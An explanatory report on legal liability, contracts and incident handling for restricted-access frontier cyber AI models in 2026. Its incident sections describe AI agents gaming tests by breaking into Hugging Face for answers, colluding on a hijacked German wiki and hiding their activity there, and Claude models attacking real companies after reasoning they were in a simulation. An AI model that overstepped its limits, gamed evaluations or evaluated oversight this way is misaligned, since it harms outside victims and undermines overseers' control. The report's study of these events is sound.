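# Liability and incident protocols for restricted-access frontier AI models

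## What a restricted release is and who takes part in it

In a restricted release, the company that trained an AI model (the developer) makes it available only to organisations it has chosen, usually under a special agreement. The current run of such releases began on 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable of finding and exploiting flaws in software. OpenAI and Google now run similar programmes, so many hundreds of organisations have access to models that can break into computer systems. When something goes wrong with one of these models, somebody has to work out who must be told, who pays for the damage and who may inspect or stop the release.

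In a general release, by contrast, anyone who accepts the developer's standard terms and pays the price may use the model. In internal use, only the developer's own staff and systems run it. Internal use carries risk too. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Developers also give access solely for evaluation. OpenAI let two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, use GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards. These distinctions matter legally because in the European Union, for example, most duties begin when a company first makes a model available there.

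### The programmes

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's stated purpose was to let defenders find and repair flaws before models of similar ability spread to people who would exploit them. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally.

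In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA were among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would have to wait because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

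Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology* was skeptical of the stated purpose. It noted that in 2019 OpenAI called its text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to publish, then published it in stages within the year, and that scarcity suits a premium-priced product. The defensive benefit does seem to be real. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), some participants reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. That count comes from users of the product and was published by its seller, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws have been repaired.

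Anthropic has since folded Glasswing into a wider program. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access, all of which include Mythos models, and said it would move Glasswing's members to the narrowest, Specialized Access. That level allows up to 25 users per organisation, and the US government takes part in reviewing each applicant, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Red Team Access, for firms and in-house teams that test systems by attacking them with permission, allows up to 75. Defense Access is much looser: an individual researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Defense Access is closer to a general release with an identity check than to the handpicked group of April.

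OpenAI took a different approach with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. By mid-April, OpenAI was extending it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

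OpenAI often restricts a setting of a model while keeping the model itself on general sale. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability. On 1 September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Ordinary customers can now use Astra with safeguards that make it refuse many security requests, and only Daybreak Red organisations can get it with fewer refusals.

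Levels of access can differ greatly in what they allow. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports an internal OpenAI test on requests such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards and 2 per cent through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and reserves for Red, completed 95 per cent.

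OpenAI tells customers in its guidance that approval alone does not reduce refusals; the organisation also has to enable Daybreak for the request. A harmful result from an approved partner's account may therefore have come from the version that anyone can buy, so anyone investigating the incident needs to know whether Daybreak was enabled.

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The program gives governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms early use of Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, also started there. *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (Business Today) reported on the model's restricted start with selected cybersecurity partners on 30 September,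 and Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The restriction was a two-week stage before general release, so whether an Argon incident involved a restricted release depends on whether it happened before 13 October.

At the end of November 2026 the position was this:

| Model | Status | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Restricted, though loosely at the lowest level | Users whom Anthropic has approved for its Cyber Verification Program |
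| GPT-6 Astra, standard safeguards | General release | OpenAI's ordinary customers |
| GPT-6 Astra, reduced refusals | Restricted | Daybreak Red organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Restricted | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval for this model |
| Gemini cyber models | Restricted | Fairwind partners |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General release since 13 October | Paying customers |

### From the developer to the outside victim

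There may be several companies between the developer and the person harmed. The first is often a cloud host, which runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. Glasswing participants could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The host's technical set-up affects what anyone can find out later. Anthropic by default requires human review of automated safety warnings. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support such review, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers it has exempted from its data retention rules.

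A partner is an organisation approved to use the restricted model for its own work. The three developers have different rules for partners that bring in contractors. Under Anthropic's rules, a testing firm hired by an electricity company, for example, should apply in its own name, and it needs a separate approval before it can use the model on a client's behalf. Under the usual form of that approval, the client receives finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed and never instructs the model itself. OpenAI does not let Daybreak customers pass access on to their own customers or other outsiders, but its separate partner programme lets approved firms build its models into products for their clients. Google limits access to a partner's internal security teams and forbids partners to share or sell it, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

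One company can have several of these roles. Google was a launch partner in Glasswing, hosted Mythos Preview on its cloud, and develops competing models. A separate contract may govern each role, so one has to establish which role a company was acting in before determining what it owes.

An outside victim is a person or organisation that the model harms and that has no contract with the developer or the partner. It might be a business whose server the model broke into, or a hospital that depended on that server. A client of the testing firm is not an outside victim, since it has a contract to rely on. The number of outside victims could be very large. Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. That estimate covers attacks from any source, with or without an AI model, but it indicates the kind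 of systems partners use these models on.

Evaluators are outside this chain. They get the model from the developer to test it, and have no customers who depend on its output. Their tests can still affect third parties. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the industrial security company Dragos ran Daybreak Red models in a mock power plant, and that GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in engineering software for protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers. Such a finding matters to the software's maker and to every plant that runs it. Governments can also intervene from outside the chain, as the US government did when it ordered all access to Mythos 5 suspended.

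### Four kinds of event

Unauthorised use is when someone the developer has not approved runs the model on the developer's or the host's servers, for example with a stolen password. The April 2026 access to Mythos Preview is an example. The developer can end such use by closing the account, and may have records of what the intruder did.

Theft of weights is harder to undo. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines and remove its safeguards. The developer receives no usage records from the copy and cannot switch it off. Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, can have a result similar to partial theft, but it counts as unauthorised use or misuse because no weights are copied. OpenAI reports that groups are attempting distillation, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6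 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

An approved partner misuses the model when it goes beyond what its approval covers. Misuse ranges from extortion by a rogue employee to a well-meaning tester's scan of a server outside the approved scope. It also includes breaches that harm nobody. For example, Anthropic can remove a firm from its programme merely for serving customers without permission. Vetting reduces the risk of misuse but does not eliminate it, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

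In the remaining kind of event, the model acts beyond its task and no human intends the harm. Business Standard reports that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with reduced refusals. The models got out onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the solutions to the test.

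OpenAI has since published figures on how often its cyber models stay within the permitted targets, according to ETV Bharat. GPT-5.6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope in 94.49 per cent of tests. GPT-6 Cyber avoided this in 99.93 per cent, and in 100 per cent when it also had a deployment prompt (standing instructions that accompany the model in use). These are the developer's own tests, and real networks are messier. If GPT-6 Cyber's rate carried over to them, a partner that ran 10,000 jobs without the prompt could expect about seven to go outside the approved scope.

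Because the prompt affects the model's behaviour, this kind of event can also be hard to distinguish from misuse. If a partner leaves out instructions that would have kept the model within its limits, a lawyer for the victim will argue that the partner was careless and that the model's behaviour was foreseeable. Whether the event was misuse can be determined only from the instructions and the logs.

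### Paying and reporting

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show what a careful company in the defendant's position would have done, that the defendant did less, and that this failure caused the loss. Restricted models have little settled practice to compare with, so a court might well look to the precautions that developers require of their partners, such as background checks and short-lived access keys. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove a lack of care, but still has to prove the harm and its cause, and under rules on defective products usually the defect as well. If thieves copied a model's weights despite excellent security and used them in an attack, a negligence claim against the developer would probably fail, but a strict liability claim might succeed if a rule covered the case.

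Contracts can then change who bears the cost. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims, and a liability cap limits what one party to the contract can recover from the other. Suppose a model gets out of a partner's network and into the systems of an unrelated company, which loses $10 million, sues the partner and wins. If the partner's contract caps the developer's liability at $1 million, the partner can recover only that much from the developer and bears the other $9 million, even if the developer was mostly to blame.

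The cap does not normally bind the unrelated company, which never agreed to it and may try to sue the developer for the full $10 million. If the suit succeeds, the developer pays and, if the partner has promised to indemnify it, claims the money back from the partner. If the partner is insolvent, the developer bears the loss.

A duty to report an incident is separate from a duty to pay compensation. A company may have to report to a regulator, a contractual partner or the people at risk before anyone has lost anything, whereas compensation normally requires a loss. A developer might report a theft of weights on time and owe no compensation, or it might owe millions over an event that no reporting law covers. A fine for missing a deadline usually goes to the state rather than the victim. But a delay can increase the compensation a company owes if the victim could have disconnected its systems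 after a prompt warning.

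## What went wrong in 2026

Of the incidents described below, only the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview involved a restricted release. In the others, OpenAI, Anthropic or an outside evaluator was training or testing a model when it got onto the internet and used other people's systems without permission. Developers run such tests with many of the usual safeguards off, so the tests give some idea of what could go wrong when a partner uses a model that refuses fewer requests.

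### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, and Arab News summarised the report in *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member of the forum worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials to get in. Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

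The contractor worked for the developer, not for one of the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's vetting of partners therefore had no bearing on this breach.

It isn't clear when Anthropic noticed the unauthorised access, or whether it knew before reporters called. Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that on 22 April the company confirmed it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The group had been using the model regularly for two weeks by then, and on 23 April Fortune, citing Bloomberg, wrote that it still had access.

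Nobody has reported any harm. The group gave the model only simple tasks such as building websites, partly to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. This account comes from Bloomberg's source, and outsiders cannot check it without Anthropic's usage records. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the intrusion reached its own systems or any others beyond the vendor's.

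Tom's Hardware also reported that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models. VKTR noted in April that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group still had access, or whether it had used the model's hacking abilities.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face originated in OpenAI's internal testing. Of the two models involved, the unreleased one did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" in its first public account, on 21 July. A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

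OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack before it began. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own) exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

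On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal software server, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. In the 26 August technical report that gives these dates, OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the problem on 5 July either did not know about the messages between agents or did not understand their significance.

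The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected passwords and keys for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also took private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account, and put some of what they took into public areas of the site.

The agents wanted the solutions to a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring required more, so the attack didn't improve their scores. In its recorded reasoning, one agent described the use of a leaked Hugging Face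 credential as "arguably unauthorized".

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. On 16 July it told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and promised to contact any partners or customers whose data was affected. It did not yet know whose model was responsible.

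Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse in its investigation, but safeguards on the first commercial models it tried blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the two companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same attack. Hugging Face learned who was behind the attack nine days after the first break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

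Shutting the model down took longer. OpenAI began stopping the test as soon as it investigated the alert, and by 23 July staff reported that all work with that family of research models had ended. On 29 July they found one more version and shut it down too.

By OpenAI's count, the agents had also accessed four accounts on four services run by other companies. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched part of the attack from there. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the affected services directly.

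OpenAI let three outside researchers examine how its agents had behaved. They spent a total of six days at the company for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack.

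OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period leaves out the alert of 27 June, the server failure of 4 July and everything OpenAI did after it discovered the attack. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of those events. That account includes unflattering details, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on it to report that OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several warnings.

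### Anthropic's review and the evaluator Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found worrying runs that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, each involving a different organisation's systems, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes all three.

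The testing was partly outsourced. The models were working in, or interacting with, a test environment belonging to Irregular, an evaluator that builds hacking exercises for Anthropic. Each exercise gave the model a fictional target and asked it to break in and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, and it mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

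The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had chosen a name for its fictional company that matched the web address of a real one. In four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run the model eventually identified the company as real in its recorded reasoning, but it carried on.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site where programmers download code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically checks new packages for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but it then persuaded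 itself it was in a simulation.

An unreleased research model caused the third incident. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real. Anthropic notes that this model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop for that reason, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

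None of the victims had complained before Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings on 30 July. It had also told the package site's operators, whose security systems had already removed the package. An attack in April could therefore have gone unnoticed for about three months, and it came to light only because another developer had a worse one.

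Irregular's share of the blame is unsettled. In July, Anthropic attributed the internet access to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither knew of it. Anthropic's instructions for Irregular's exercises wrongly stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search. Both companies could have checked the connections beforehand or read the logs more carefully. Anthropic said it would handle the repairs as though it alone were responsible, while Irregular was carrying out its own investigation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the access to "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment", which shifts more of the blame toward Irregular.

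Anthropic's view of its models also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By 31 August it also faulted the models for reasoning their way to convenient conclusions and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. At that point it was still planning an independent review by METR.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model getting into someone else's systems (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The partner is presumably Irregular, which was involved in the first three incidents. The much larger search is somewhat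 reassuring about the rest of Anthropic's testing, though Anthropic carried it out itself.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, reported a similar problem in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cyber tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain that case.

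Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened in Irregular's exercises, and OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack. Even if both are right, these claims are less reassuring when a partner's version lacks some of those safeguards.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. They used the site as a message board to swap answers on a timed test. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. It stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI intervened, and resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

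This incident did not involve a restricted release either. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the agents as "believed to be OpenAI's", and the reported activity fits the internal training and testing OpenAI was running at the time.

A volunteer moderator spotted the first spam on 2 June. For six weeks the moderator spent part of every evening deleting pages one at a time, tens of hours in total (Business Today, 2026). The agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". In their messages, they also discussed how to hide what they were doing and, in some cases, how to tamper with the site. The known harm is the damage to the wiki and the moderator's lost time.

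The moderator had clearly noticed the edits before late August, but they looked like ordinary spam. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* was wrong to claim that nobody noticed until then. The connection with OpenAI became public only after a group of researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, searched for signs of stray agents. They found more than 15,000 edits and shared their report with Reuters, which published the story in early September. Volunteers then found more sites where agents had gathered.

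What OpenAI should have disclosed is in dispute. Reuters' sources said the company had known about the wiki for weeks without making it public, according to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. The spokesperson also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in a report on that attack. This explains why the wiki was missing from that report, but not why OpenAI did not announce it separately.

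### An invented case

None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone or bankrupted a business. The following hypothetical case shows how the rules would apply if a restricted release led to serious harm.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 February | A developer begins a restricted release to 60 partners, some of them in the EU. |
| 1 March | A contractor working for one partner shares a credential, and outsiders start using the model. |
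| 10 March | The partner notices, after the outsiders have used the model for nine days. |
| 11 March | The partner tells the developer, which cuts off the access the same day. |
| 15 March | Logs show that the outsiders used the model to break into two organisations. |

The first outside victim, a logistics firm in California, lost $40 million in business. The second was a hospital in Germany, where the break-in cost €8 million and two patients suffered serious harm.

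As with Mythos Preview, the outsiders got in through a contractor, but this contractor worked for a partner rather than for the developer. The outsiders did not copy the model's weights. The partner took a day to pass on what it knew, and four more days passed before anyone connected the model with the two break-ins.

The partner had paid the developer $3 million in fees over the past year, less than a tenth of what the logistics firm lost.

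## The first response and the access agreement

In the hypothetical case, the partner notices on 10 March that outsiders are using its access to the model. Statutes may require a report to a government, but most of what the partner and developer must do in the next few hours comes from their contract and company policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish standard contracts for business customers. OpenAI also has an addendum for customers who get its models with fewer refusals, which it included in its application form for Trusted Access for Cyber in August 2026. It has since renamed the form for Daybreak and may have changed the terms. The agreements that Glasswing partners signed do not appear to be public, and they may differ from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ordinary business customers accept.

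The clauses described below come from the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's standard Services Agreement. A newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, so anyone handling a real incident should check the current wording. A partner that uses OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock has a separate agreement.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards they apply to dangerous models. A partner probably can't enforce one as a contract. Anthropic's terms make several documents part of the agreement, including its usage policy and data processing addendum, but not its safety framework.

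### Noticing the breach and cutting off access

Both developers hold the customer responsible for everything that happens through its account. Neither standard contract expressly requires the customer to watch for intruders, so the partner's failure to notice the intrusion for nine days may not in itself breach the contract. Anthropic may ask more of its Glasswing partners. The organisations it added in June had to meet its security requirements before they got access, but its announcement did not list those requirements.

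OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* tells approved organisations to reserve a workspace for internal security work and keep customer-facing products out of it. This separation should help in an incident, because an intruder is easier to spot in a workspace with few users, and the partner can close that workspace without taking its own products offline.

The developer may be the first to notice an incident. OpenAI's *Security Measures* commits the company to keeping a response plan for events that compromise the confidentiality, availability or integrity of its services or of customer data. It isn't clear that such a plan covers an intruder who signs in with a valid key, leaves OpenAI's systems intact and attacks somebody else.

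Under the standard agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer's access if the customer breaks the rules or if suspension is necessary to prevent or end a security emergency. It must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first and to keep an emergency suspension narrow. If a single user is the problem, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user, and may do so itself if the customer is slow to act. The addendum for restricted access goes further and lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary, including ending access without a refund.

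Anthropic may suspend some or all of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or that the customer or its users are breaking the rules. It accepts no liability for any losses the suspension causes the customer.

These clauses all allow the developer to cut off access, but none requires it to. In the invented case, the developer acted on the day it heard from the partner. If it had waited until 15 March, the partner would have had little basis for a complaint under the contract, but an outside victim could use the delay as evidence of negligence.

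### Preserving the logs

Only the logs can show what the outsiders asked the model to do and which organisations they attacked. Whether those logs are kept can depend on whether the developer suspends the partner or terminates its contract. When a contract ends, OpenAI must delete the customer's content within thirty days, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise. Suspension doesn't start that period. If the developer in the invented case had terminated on these terms on 11 March, it would have had to delete the partner's content by 10 April.

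OpenAI has the right to keep abusive content for longer when this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. Again, it isn't required to, so a victim can't rely on it to do so.

Under Anthropic's terms, a customer's prompts and the model's answers are the customer's confidential information. Anthropic must destroy them promptly if the customer asks, except for backups and anything it keeps to comply with the law. A partner that expects to be sued could therefore ask Anthropic to destroy records that a victim needs.

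In the United States, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep the relevant records, even if its contract would otherwise let it delete them. A victim's lawyer should therefore write to the developer, the partner and any cloud host as early as possible, asking each to preserve its logs. The host's copy may matter most where Anthropic has exempted a Bedrock customer from its data retention rules.

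### Telling the other party

The clearest duty in the first hours is the partner's duty to tell the developer, and it is stricter for restricted models than for ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* separately sets a deadline for the company's own suppliers. Such a rule would matter in a breach like the one in April, when outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor.

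| Document | What triggers the duty to notify | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's standard agreement | The customer becomes aware of unauthorised access | Promptly |
| OpenAI's addendum for restricted access | The partner knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised access, or use for an unapproved purpose | Immediately |
| Anthropic's standard terms | The customer believes that someone has compromised its account, or that the account is under an attack that may harm the service | Promptly |
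| OpenAI's supplier measures | The supplier becomes aware of an actual or suspected security incident | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours |

The addendum also covers misuse by the partner's own staff. If the partner reasonably suspects that an employee has used the model against a competitor's server, it has to report the employee to OpenAI.

In the invented case, the partner took a day to tell the developer, which is probably prompt but hard to call immediate. The difference matters most if the outsiders did further damage during that day, because the developer could have stopped them. Anthropic requires formal notices to be in writing, and they take effect only on receipt, so a partner that telephones its contact there should also send an email.

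Partners have much less assurance that the developer will tell them about a breach on its own side. Neither company's standard terms require this in their main text. Both companies cover personal data in separate addenda, and EU data protection law requires a company that handles personal data on another's behalf to report breaches to that other company without undue delay. But if thieves copied a model's weights without touching any customer's data, a partner on these terms might first learn of it from the news.

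### Warning outside victims

By 15 March the developer knows that the outsiders used its model against a logistics firm and a hospital. Neither developer's main terms require anyone to warn the firm or the hospital, and the confidentiality clauses can hinder a warning.

OpenAI's agreement has an exception that lets it share information about abusive content as reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm, once it has suspended or terminated the customer's access. Anthropic's confidentiality clause has no such exception, though it allows Anthropic to disclose a customer's confidential information to outsiders when the law or a court requires it. The partner can solve the problem by consenting to disclosure, and Anthropic could probably tell the hospital that it had been attacked without sharing any prompts. But getting consent takes time, and the hospital's technicians would want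 the details.

It's also uncertain whether an intruder's prompts count as the partner's confidential information. Anthropic's definition covers prompts from the customer and its "Users", meaning the customer's customers and end users. An outsider using someone else's password doesn't fit either description well. The same uncertainty affects who pays for the harm.

OpenAI's standard agreement also prohibits either side from making a public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. A partner should be able to warn the hospital privately, but it might need OpenAI's approval for a press release saying that intruders had used its OpenAI account.

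### The dispute over Glasswing's confidentiality terms

The best-known objection to such clauses came from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey. He wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Glasswing partners had signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from telling other organisations about critical software flaws they had found with Mythos Preview. His office published the letter in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

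Gottheimer argued that many organisations run the same software, so a large hospital with access to Mythos could find a flaw that also exposed dozens of smaller hospitals. The smaller hospitals would not have access and might not be able to afford it. If the contract stopped the large hospital from telling them about the flaw, they would stay exposed. He accepted that partners should vet the people they told. He also asked OpenAI and other developers to let their partners share such information, including with the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

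Anthropic disputed part of this. According to CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, a spokesperson said there was never "a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners had asked for the confidentiality protections in their agreements. Partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and some worried that attackers would target them.

That worry is reasonable, since a list of a bank's unrepaired flaws would help anyone who wants to attack it. It justifies stopping Anthropic and the other partners from passing on the bank's secrets, but not stopping the bank from sharing its own. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the model's answers belong to the customer, and the confidentiality clause restricts only the party that receives information. A partner bound only by those terms could therefore have warned anyone about a flaw it had found.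 If Gottheimer described the duties correctly, the Glasswing agreements were more restrictive than the standard terms.

In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement in Glasswing and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. CNA reports that they may inform security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, while Anthropic said the programme had matured. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* adds that partners can deal with affected companies directly, which makes Anthropic less likely to become a bottleneck.

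The change greatly weakened the objection, but it only allowed partners to share findings and didn't require them to. A partner that finds a serious flaw in someone else's software may still keep quiet. Anthropic's statement was about findings made with the model, and news that a partner has lost control of its access isn't clearly a finding. A cautious lawyer might therefore want Anthropic's agreement before letting the partner tell anyone else.

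### How partners disclose software flaws

Anthropic allows partners to share flaws subject to responsible-disclosure norms. Under these norms, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and allows time for a repair before publishing the details. Ninety days is common, but Anthropic's statement, as CNA reported it, did not set a period. The addendum for OpenAI's programme also permits responsible disclosure without setting a period. It bars partners from testing live systems without authorisation, so a partner that suspects a flaw in a supplier's running service needs the supplier's permission before trying to confirm it.

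Disclosure norms developed when skilled people needed a long time to find a serious flaw. According to a letter from the Office of Congressman Latta, more than 99 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore withheld several details of its disclosure process. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck. It was working on making reports easier for open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, to sort and act on.

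A fixed disclosure deadline is hard to apply. If a partner sends a small project 200 valid reports in a week, the maintainers may not be able to fix every flaw in 90 days, and publishing on schedule would reveal the unfixed ones to attackers. Waiting indefinitely isn't safe either, because other people with similar models may find the same flaws. The published terms let the partner decide how long to wait.

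### Restoring access

OpenAI's standard agreement requires it to make reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once it has verified that the customer has fixed the problem. Anthropic makes a similar promise for problems that can be fixed. Neither contract defines what counts as a fix. For restricted access, OpenAI may also demand further documents or assurances, or impose new conditions. Since OpenAI can take any action it considers necessary, a partner would struggle to force it to reopen an account.

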